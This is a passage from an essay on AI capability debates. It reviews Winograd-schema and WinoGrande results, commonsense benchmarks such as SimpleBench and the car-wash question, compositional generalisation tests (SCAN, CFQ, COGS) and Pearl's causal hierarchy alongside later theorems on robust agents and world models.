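The researchers who set this record did not trust it, because they knew that about one in seven of the original sentences could be solved using word associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. The researchers built WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems, to find out how much such clues mattered.

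Paid workers wrote the sentences in pairs, and other workers threw out the unclear ones. That left 53,000 problems. An algorithm called AfLite then looked for clues that people would miss:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems and set those aside. Use it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random 10,000 problems, and let each one predict the answers to the rest.
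3. Work out, for every problem, what share of the predictions was right.
4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest shares, provided that each share is at least 75%. Repeat until fewer than 500 qualify.

One pair that AfLite flagged is about a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks. If he found "them" exciting, the answer is the balls, and if he found them dull, it is the blocks. A program can get both right by matching pleasant words with pleasant words and unpleasant with unpleasant. Pairing the sentences doesn't prevent this, because the word that changes between them is also the clue.

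The filter left 12,282 problems. People scored 94.0% on the test portion and RoBERTa 79.1%. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that high scores on the older tests might reflect clues in the data and exaggerate how much common sense machines had. But part of the gap may come from the filter itself. AfLite filters problems using the numbers RoBERTa produces to represent them, so it cannot distinguish a superficial clue from something RoBERTa had properly learned, and it tends to remove problems that are easy for RoBERTa.

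The gap soon closed. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated from their results that 2019 methods would need more than 118,000 training problems to match people. In 2021 a larger model reached 91% after training on WinoGrande together with several other commonsense tests. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

WinoGrande also had faults that the original lacked. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered problems had lost their twin, so a rule based on word order could score above 50%. Some problems contained their own answers. One described round tables and square tablecloths, and the solver had to say which were square.

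### "Defeat"

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, wrote the 2022 paper with Marcus and two others. All five agreed that machines had largely beaten the challenge, but concluded that solving Winograd schemas was no substitute for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

Their main reason was that they had assumed machines would have to solve the problem the way people seem to. A person uses knowledge about sizes and containers to understand the trophy sentence, and can use the same knowledge to pack a box, follow a film or program a robot. A network fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to apply what it learned only to pronouns. The schemas also covered only a small part of everyday knowledge. They included hardly anything on crafts or farming, for example, and only one schema was about what people know of each other's beliefs.

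Other research supported these doubts. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tightened the marking and corrected for clues in the data and for knowledge that the models had picked up in training, and the scores of existing models fell significantly. In other studies, systems that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for the choice.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis of this in an email on February 5, 2011. He predicted that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did nothing to solve the problem of understanding. He wrote that Winograd's sentence was one type of example among thousands, and that it was misleading to treat it as the crux. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that year that a smart graduate student could probably crack the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that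 scored 72.5%.

### Did the critics move the target?

People who think AI has made real progress often complain that critics set a test, then say it never mattered once a machine passes it. The Winograd challenge is a good example. In 2012 its designers wrote that the test was "agnostic" about method and that, if statistics over large bodies of text worked better than explicit knowledge, "so be it". In a 2022 paper, two of them called a good score "weak and unconvincing proof" of common sense and said that a system had scored 91% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If every high score is treated as evidence that the test was flawed, no score could ever be evidence that a machine has common sense.

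The designers have a defence. Their 2012 paper also said that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". Hofstadter's objection came years before any machine succeeded, so he did not invent it to explain away a success. The 2022 paper also admitted a mistake.

The appeal to the spirit of the test is the weakest part of this defence. The test was supposed to reveal whether a network trained on text has acquired knowledge of the world, so its designers could not assume the answer. The evidence from explanations and corrected scores is better, because it shows that success at resolving pronouns did not carry over even to closely related tasks. Given that evidence, the designers were right to stop treating the test as a marker of common sense.

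But much of that evidence concerns systems with special training on pronoun problems. GPT-3 had none, and scored 88.3% on the original sentences. It may have memorized some of them, since they had been on the web for years. Hofstadter was right that systems would pass the test without settling the question of understanding, but he was mostly wrong to expect that engineers would do it with tricks for one narrow puzzle. The method that worked was general and improved results on many language tasks at once.

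Kocijan and colleagues suggested that better tests would be to read a long document and answer open-ended questions about it, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both. Anyone who accepted those tests in 2022 should grant that the models have gained much of the common sense the tests were meant to measure.

In assessing the case for dismissing general AI risk, the speed of progress on Winograd schemas matters more than whether they tested common sense. In 2016 the best system scored barely better than chance on a task that seemed to need common sense, and three years later a system came close to human accuracy. Even if that system had no common sense, the failures of 2016 were no guide to how soon it would arrive.

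### Everyday reasoning in 2026

By 2022 Davis had collected 157 benchmarks of common sense. Models have since scored close to the maximum on several early ones, including HellaSwag, according to Codesota's *Commonsense Reasoning*. Researchers have responded by writing questions that are easy for people but hard for models.

SimpleBench, a well-known example, has 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. A model's score is its average over five attempts, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives 41.7% for OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview and 83.7% for people. The title is now out of date, because on September 8, 2026 the leaderboard showed 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The human figure comes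 from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it could easily be five points too high or too low. The best models are about level with people on this test.

Chatbots had more trouble with a much simpler question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Early in 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four of them, and all four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the mistake online soon connected it with the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how a machine could know which unstated facts matter.

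*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined seven models more closely by varying the distance. A longer distance is a good reason to drive to a coffee shop, but it should make no difference on a trip to a car wash, where the answer is always to drive. Yet in all seven models the preference for walking fell with distance along a curve of the same shape for both trips. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly fixed amount but did not override the effect of distance. Six models favoured walking 100 metres to the car wash under every phrasing of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but its curve had the same shape, so it seems to have reached the right answer by weighting the same two considerations differently.

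A model's instructions can also greatly change the result. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when its only instructions were a short scheme for structuring its reasoning. When the same scheme was part of a longer set of instructions from a commercial product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version of those instructions and six of 20 with another.

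The result on one question may be a fluke, so Wu, Xue and colleagues built 1,145 similar requests for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). Each was for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. The models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a request increased.

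Some of these failures occurred even though the model had the relevant knowledge. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem and went ahead anyway in 44% of cases. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from several models and asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models could often supply it. Simple changes to the instructions also removed much of the weakness. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have common sense but fail to apply it. This is convincing for cases where a model had noticed the problem, but less so for the 31% of requests that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out without objection.

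These percentages come from a search for failures, as with adversarial images, so they do not measure how often models make such mistakes in daily use. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their requests until a strong model failed, then selected the ones that worked best. They also did not test the models that led SimpleBench in September. Their results do show that capable models of 2026 could still miss things most people would notice at once, and that a high average score does not guarantee that a model will avoid such mistakes.

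### What one test can show

The value of a marker depends on how likely a system *without* the ability is to pass it. By the rules of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(pass | common sense) / P(pass | no common sense)

where the odds are those that the system has common sense. Suppose that a system with common sense would pass 95% of the time. If a system without it would pass only 1% of the time, as Levesque and colleagues more or less assumed, a pass multiplies the odds by 95. If some other method lets 80% of such systems pass, it multiplies them by only about 1.2.

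A failure loses less of its weight as evidence than a success does when we move from the first assumption to the second. It divides the odds that a machine has common sense by about 20 on the first assumption and by four on the second. So the sceptics of 2016 had better evidence that machines lacked common sense than the enthusiasts of 2019 had that machines possessed it.

The same problem affects any single test used as a marker of general AI. People who are good at one mental task are usually good at others, so an employer can learn a good deal from a short exam, but machines need not have the same pattern of skills. Developers also aim at a test once it becomes famous, which the University of Sydney (2026) likens to cramming for an exam. Kocijan and colleagues add that the easiest tests to mark tend to be the least conclusive. A free conversation about packing a suitcase would reveal more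 than a choice between two nouns, but it would bring back the disagreements between judges that Levesque had wanted to avoid.

Epoch AI proposes replacing some classic benchmarks with problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics whose answers a computer can easily check. No model can have memorised the answers. This method can test abilities at the edge of human knowledge, but it cannot test common sense, which consists of things that almost everybody already knows.

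## Can networks combine known parts in new ways?

A long-standing complaint about neural networks is that they may learn the parts of a language without being able to combine them in new ways. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anybody who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, and argued that it exists because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. A neural network doesn't have to work that way. It could learn to handle the first sentence and still fail on the second, much as BERT mixed up the judge and the lawyer.

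Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that a system learned in other combinations. A vocabulary of 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs allows a billion sentences of the form "noun verbs noun", and longer sentences allow far more, so no training set can contain them all. A system that needed examples of most combinations would learn very slowly and keep failing on new sentences.

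Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, the way a mind stores its thoughts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that most later tests measure behaviour instead. A network might pass such a test by a trick, or fail it despite having well-structured representations, because it doesn't use them.

### A language of thirteen words

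The best-known test uses sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. The network's encoder converts the input into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to produce the output one symbol at a time.

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, invented a tiny language called SCAN for testing them. It has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct string of actions:

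| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| walk after jump twice | JUMP JUMP WALK |

"Walk", "run" and "look" work just like "jump". A person who has worked out the rules can carry out any command in the language. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network designs, which read a command one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and counted an answer as correct only if every action was right.

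In the random split, the networks trained on 80% of the commands, and the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. Another network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840. This is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Even a training set with 2% of the commands contained every phrase without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test commands, so the networks mostly had to join phrases they had already seen.

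The length split was harder. The networks trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions and were then tested on commands that take 24 to 48. The best design scored 20.8%. It often stopped too early, and when Lake and Baroni forced it to continue to the right length, its score rose to 60.2%.

The third split came closest to testing Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge. During training, the networks saw "jump" many times, but only as a command on its own. They also saw every command that used only the other verbs, such as "run twice". They then had to carry out "jump twice" and thousands of other commands containing "jump". The best design got 1.2% of them right.

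Lake and Baroni ran the same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", and the best score was 90.3%. This is probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it in many contexts, whereas they had produced JUMP only as a complete answer. Inside one network, the numbers representing "run" closely resembled those for "look" and "walk", but the numbers for "jump" did not closely resemble those for any other command, so the network had not learned that "jump" was the same kind of command as "walk".

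Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. In the "turn left" experiment, one failed on this command:

jump right and turn left → RTURN JUMP LTURN

The same network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice", which needs the same three actions and one more LTURN. It is hard to imagine a person who could do the second but not the first.

### Rules or piles of examples?

"Jump" was an unusual case because the networks had no evidence that it was a verb like the others. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, avoided this problem by testing only new combinations of words that had appeared often in training. In one experiment, they left commands containing "jump around right" out of training but kept "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right". The network scored 98.4% on the missing commands. In another, they left out "around right"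 with all four verbs. Training still included "around left" with every verb and "right" in many other phrases, but the network scored only 2.5%.

The network's mistakes were as odd as before. Given the command "walk around right", it turned left at one of the four turns, although it carried out the longer command "jump right after walk around right" correctly.

Loula and colleagues then put examples of "around right" with a single verb back into the training set. With 64 of them, the network was correct on about 70% of the "jump around right" commands, and its accuracy peaked at 512 examples. The network seemed to learn the pattern more gradually than someone who had grasped the rule would, though examples with one verb were enough for it to extend the pattern to others.

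A high score on SCAN does not prove composition either. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) noticed that a program can translate SCAN commands almost phrase by phrase, without tracking what it has already written. They gave their networks attention, which lets the decoder look back at particular words of the input, and then cut the connections that fed the decoder its previous output. Removing these connections raised the scores of two designs on the "turn left" test, from 81% to 92% and from 59% to 91%.

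Another experiment reversed the task, so networks had to find a command for a given string of actions. Here the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which half of the command the network has already written. The damaged networks scored below 20% on the reversed "turn left" test, while intact networks scored 44% and 56%.

Bastings and colleagues also showed that some of the original failure came from how Lake and Baroni had trained their networks. Lake and Baroni's best network for this task scored 38% after training with eight longer commands containing "jump". Networks with attention and a better rule for when to stop training scored nearly 90% with the same number of such commands. None of these networks handled longer commands containing "jump" well if they had seen the word only by itself.

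### How new is a new combination?

SCAN's splits reflect its inventors' guesses about what is hard. *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, by Keysers, Schärli and colleagues at Google (2019), instead introduced a general measure, along with a dataset called CFQ. CFQ contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a network has to translate into database queries.

A program generated the questions from a set of rules. Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom and each combination of rules a compound. Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The question "Who produced Inception?" then contains familiar atoms in a new compound. To measure how similar two sets of questions are, they take the share pₖ of each item k in the training set and its share qₖ in the test set, and compute

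C = Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

C is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common, and the divergence is 1 − C. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value means that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. For example, a compound that makes up half of the test set but only 1% of the training set adds about 0.34 to C, compared with 0.07 if α were 0.5.

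Keysers and colleagues then had a program divide the questions into training and test sets so that the atoms were almost equally common in both (a divergence of at most 0.02) while the compounds differed as much as possible (a divergence of about 0.7). Three network designs scored 97% or more on a random split but only 15% to 19% on these splits, despite training on about 96,000 questions. They typically left out part of the question. For example, the best system ignored "female" in a question about a "female Spanish film producer". Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same for networks designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

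Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary English. A network reads a sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

This means that x₁ is a cat, x₂ is a smiling event, and the cat does the smiling. Kim and Linzen tested two kinds of recurrent network and a Transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT, in which every word can draw directly on every other word. The three scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of familiar forms, but averaged between 16% and 35% on 21 kinds of new combination.

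The average combines sharply different results from different kinds of test. The networks had some success on tests of lexical generalisation, which put a familiar word into a familiar position where the network had not seen it before. For instance, "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, and then in testing as the object of "likes". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this kind of generalisation as learning to fill fixed templates.

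Structural generalisation requires a new arrangement of whole phrases. In the training sentences, phrases like "the cake on the plate" come only after the verb, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The networks scored zero or close to it on test sentences that put such phrases before the verb, such as "The cake on the table burned". They also failed when clauses were nested more deeply than in training ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced"). A Transformer five times as large did no better overall. Kim and Linzen concluded that higher scores would probably require networks with a stronger built-in bias towards grammatical structure.

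### Three kinds of repair

One fix is to build rules for combining parts into the system. Older programs based on grammatical rules generalise in this way by design. By 2020, according to Kim and Linzen, a network that treated all verbs as interchangeable had solved SCAN's new-verb tests, though there was minimal progress on the length split, which tests longer sequences than those in training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* argues that built-in structure is necessary. Hybrids of networks and symbolic rules have since reached perfect scores on some of these tests. But a designer who builds in the rules of a small artificial language has done much of the work the network was supposed to do, and nobody has a complete set of rules for English.

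A second repair changes the training data instead of the network. Researchers have added copies of SCAN sentences with invented verbs in place of the real ones, so that "walk left twice" also appears as "walk2 left twice". In 2022 Patel and colleagues found that adding enough verbs brought Transformers close to perfect accuracy on "jump". Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, warn that some methods of this kind succeed by recreating the test sentences and adding them to the training set, so the network no longer has to generalise.

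The third repair is to train networks directly to combine known parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023 with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented words and meanings. In each task, the network received a few worked examples and had to carry out new commands. Memorising word meanings from earlier tasks was no use, and only skill in combining new words helped in every task.

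They compared the network with people who had to learn made-up words from a handful of examples. People gave the systematic answer about four times in five, and the network did about as well. It also made some typical human mistakes, such as assuming each word stands for exactly one symbol. So people, whose performance was the standard behind Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge, were imperfect at this task, and an ordinary Transformer could match them after suitable training. But the method did not solve SCAN's length split or the structural cases in COGS.

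An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, studied small Transformers trained on a language like SCAN. They measured how well one could compute a network's representation of a phrase such as "jump twice" from its representations of the parts. When they added meaningless words to the training commands, this measure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the networks to score better on this measure also raised their accuracy. These results partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that systematic behaviour depends on structured representations, but they show that a network can acquire more of that structure through training.

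### Is the network at fault, or its training?

For several years, researchers took the near-zero scores on structural generalisation as evidence of a weakness in Transformers. They are now considering three other explanations.

*ReCOGS* (2023) attributes networks' failures on the COGS benchmark to incidental details of its notation. For example, COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a network that has never seen a phrase like "on the plate" near the start of a sentence has also never had to attach one to a low-numbered variable. Changes that broke up these regularities, such as inserting "um" into sentences, raised accuracy on sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table" from 0% to about 20%.

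Others consider the test unfair. As Moisio and colleagues recount, Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a training set has to include examples of each grammatical operation applied to every kind of phrase that the operation is applied to in the test. The structural cases in COGS break this rule on purpose. In 2025 Jabbar and colleagues went further and called the test with "the cake on the table" ill-posed.

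Moisio and colleagues reject both the charge of unfairness and the claim that Transformers are inherently bad at structure. They blame a lack of variety. COGS has hundreds of nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase like "a cat", and a phrase like "a cat on a mat". A network that sees so few kinds has little reason to infer that noun phrases are interchangeable. To test this, they added new kinds of phrase to the training sentences, one after another, but never put a phrase like "a cat on a mat" in subject position. Each row of the table includes the additions above it:

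| Addition to the training sentences | Accuracy on the structural test |
|---|---|
| None, only more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row rules out the amount of data as the explanation. The tenses are another check, because they add no new kinds of noun phrase, and the small gain they brought was well within the variation between training runs. In a second experiment, Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN with different numbers of verbs and phrase types. When verbs and phrase types were similarly varied, new structures were no harder for the networks than new words.

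This is good evidence that variety matters a great deal, but not a complete explanation. The last step to 92% relied on phrase types that do not exist in English. SLOG is a harder successor to COGS with many more structural tests. On SLOG, greater variety and a tidier notation together raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%. Moisio and colleagues do not claim that enough variety would make Transformers perfect.

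Their results also conflict with what Keysers and colleagues' measure, compound divergence, would predict. Adding new kinds of phrase to the training set makes it less like the test set, which raises compound divergence, but accuracy also rose. The measure predicts difficulty when the test questions become more unusual, but not when the training set becomes more varied.

Moisio and colleagues argue that it is fair to test networks on sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered, because people understand such sentences easily. They are right about people, but an adult reader has decades of experience with language, and a COGS network has 24,155 short examples. Those examples fit the rule "phrases like *the cake on the plate* come after the verb" as well as they fit the rules of English. Marcus's networks were in the same position when they were trained only on even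 numbers. A low score is evidence of which rule a network tends to learn when the data fit both, but not that it can't learn the other one. This tendency still matters, because children probably don't hear such phrases in every position either, and they learn the general rule.

### What pretraining changed

Nearly all the networks described so far were small and started from random weights, so the only language they were trained on was SCAN or COGS. Pretrained models, by contrast, have already been trained on a large part of the internet before they take these tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tested two such models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, with about eight billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with about seven billion.

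They first fine-tuned the models to imitate correct answers symbol by symbol. Then they used reinforcement learning, scoring eight complete answers to each question. The table sets their results beside those of the small networks:

| Test | Small networks | Pretrained, fine-tuned | Pretrained, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations | 16–35% | 81–82% | 83–84% |
| CFQ, greatest divergence | 15–19% | 79–81% | 81–84% |
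| SCAN, longer commands | at most 21% | 12–18% | 18–23% |

The figures come from studies that used different training methods, so small differences mean little. But the jump on COGS and CFQ is far too large for differences between the studies to explain, and most of it was present before reinforcement learning. Kim and Linzen had expected better scores to require a stronger bias towards grammatical structure, but four years later general-purpose Transformers did much better without one.

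Pretraining probably helps because ordinary text is full of sentences like "The cake on the table burned." Jabbar and colleagues found that pretrained models had no trouble with that part of COGS, and argued that the structure was no longer new to them. The scores therefore do not prove that the models can master an unfamiliar structure. Training on very broad data also makes the weakness less important in practice, because the system meets fewer structures that are new to it.

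The length split is the exception. Pretraining hardly helped, and reinforcement learning still left both models below 24%. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts at each command, the fine-tuned model found the right answer 23.8% of the time and the best reinforcement-trained model 24.4%. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give, on the first attempt, a right answer they could already find within ten.

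Marking whole strings as right or wrong makes this failure look worse than it is. The best model produced the correct action at about 92% of positions, but only 23% of its complete strings were perfect. A system that got each action right 95% of the time, independently of the rest, would complete a string of 30 correctly only about one time in five. People might lose count too. A model that can write out its intermediate steps, or write a short program that applies SCAN's rules, has a much easier task than one that must produce up to 48 actions directly.

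Fu and Liu write that even state-of-the-art language models cannot generalise compositionally. But the studies they cite for this claim are from 2023 or earlier, and their own results include scores above 80%, which hardly fit such an absolute claim. Their two models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models have shown this ability in less artificial settings. GPT-5.4, for example, solved competition problems in scrambled text with almost no loss of accuracy, which required combining an unusual decoding rule with mathematics, a combination that was probably rare in its training.

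Fodor and Pylyshyn may still be right that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity. But sceptics who argued from failures on these tests that general AI was remote needed the stronger claim that networks could not learn enough systematicity through training. The experiments since 2018 count against that claim, because accuracy on most of these tests rose steeply once the training data became more varied.

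## Can a system that fits curves reason about cause and effect?

Judea Pearl gave a mathematical argument for his complaint that deep learning only fits curves. A better network might improve on the poor scores on SCAN or the Winograd schemas, but it could not disprove a theorem. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that systems which learn from statistics alone cannot reason about actions or about what might have been, and therefore "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning human-level AI.

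### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, each with its own notation:

- **Association** is about seeing. P(y | x) is the probability that Y = y in cases where X happens to equal x. A shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- **Intervention** is about doing. P(y | do(x)) is the probability that Y = y when someone sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. An example is what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its prices.
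- **Counterfactuals** are about imagining. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. An example is what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his actual salary and his two years of study.

A falling barometer predicts a storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than the usual probability of a storm.

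A small example proves that data about the first level cannot always answer questions about the second. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 1 | 5% | 45% |

At least two mechanisms produce exactly this table. In the first, X causes Y. A coin toss decides X, and Y then copies X with probability 0.9. In the second, the roles of X and Y are swapped, so Y causes X.

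Now someone sets X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y goes on copying X, and

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9

If Y causes X, setting X breaks the link between them but leaves Y's coin toss alone, and

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

A billion more observations would only make the same table more precise. A network that learned from the table alone would give the same answer whichever mechanism was at work, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Some researchers told Pearl that deep learning was more than curve fitting because it is designed to avoid fitting its data too closely. He replied that the training goal makes no difference if the system uses nothing beyond the observed data, and the example supports him.

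Experiments have a similar limit at the third level. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would have got well. Both cases give the same figures. A patient who took the drug and got well would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second. Researchers cannot tell from the trial which case is true, because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

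### What the theorem leaves open

Passive data can answer questions about actions if one adds the right assumptions, and much of Pearl's own work explains how. Suppose half of all patients with a disease are severely ill and half mildly ill:

| | Share taking a drug | Recover with it | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The drug seems to help both groups. Yet overall only 58% of those who take it recover, against 72% of those who don't, because most of the people who take it are severely ill. If severity is the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, one can correct for it by averaging over the two groups:

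P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The same sum without the drug gives 60%. Pearl wrote that deep learning excels at estimating the quantities in such formulas from data. Deep learning cannot determine from these records whether the "if" condition holds, because no pattern in them would confirm or refute it.

The theorem therefore limits what anyone can conclude from a certain kind of evidence. A person who saw only the table for X and Y could not tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X either. People do better in everyday life because they have other evidence, and the theorem does not rule out machines having it too.

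A system can learn about cause and effect by acting. Every move DeepMind's Atari program made was an intervention on the game, so even in 2015 the program had more than passive data to learn from. Pearl himself noted that children learn the effects of interventions through play, and that AI planning systems learn them by carrying out actions.

Text is another source of causal knowledge. The causal hierarchy theorem, the general form of the result about X and Y, assumes that the data contain no causal claims. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) described a "loop hole" in this theorem. Physicists can try to infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can read on Wikipedia that it does. Text is passive data, but it includes the results of many experiments.

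Pearl's premise also allowed for networks that build a model of the world during training. He wrote that no learning machine "in operation today" could answer questions about interventions new to it, and that human-level AI could not emerge "solely from model-blind learning machines". Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained to predict remains model-blind.

He also did not put general AI far in the future. In *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, he expected people to program conceptual models of reality into machines in perhaps ten years, and machines to propose and test their own models after that. To dismiss AI risk using his theorem, someone also had to predict that networks would keep learning only from passive records of numbers, or that they would fail to learn causal models from anything richer.

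### Why robustness requires causal knowledge

Pearl held that a machine cannot cope with a changed environment unless it has a causal model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) formalized this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proving that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts, whatever its design, must have learned a causal model of its environment.

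The proof reconstructs the model from the choices the agent makes when told of one shift after another. In the example of X and Y, the agent guesses Y after being told that someone has set X to 1 and will also force Y to 0 with probability p. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9 × (1 − p), so the best guess is 1 until p reaches 4/9. If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − p), so the best guess is 0 for any p above zero. The value of p at which a perfect agent changes its guess therefore shows which way the cause runs and how strong it is.

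The conditions are demanding:

- The agent has to do well whichever variable someone changes, including variables it cannot see, and it knows what has changed.
- Its decision does not affect the environment, as when a program labels a picture.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that no single choice is always right.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions.

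An agent that falls slightly short of the best possible decisions still yields a causal model, though the model has small errors and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep judging patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor would have to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another, as would a medical AI.

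The theorem shows that Pearl was right that a robust general AI would need causal knowledge, and it explains some of the brittleness of the 2010s. A pneumonia classifier that relies on a metal token has not learned that the token and the lungs have different causal relations to the disease, so it fails when the tokens change. But the theorem does not require anyone to program the causal model in. If ordinary training ever produced a sufficiently robust agent, the agent would have learned the model along the way. Richens and Everitt left open whether existing training methods could produce such an agent, and pointed out that no method can if the training data do not determine the causal structure.

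In one experiment, researchers trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. So a system trained only to predict the next move had built something that worked much like a causal model, at least for a simple game.

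Later work relaxed the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered new goals in place of new environments. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose an agent can pursue goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then one can estimate P from its choices with an error of at most

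√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. The result assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the environment's rules stay the same. An agent that cares only about the next step does not need to know P. The result counts against the view Rodney Brooks defended in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal one.

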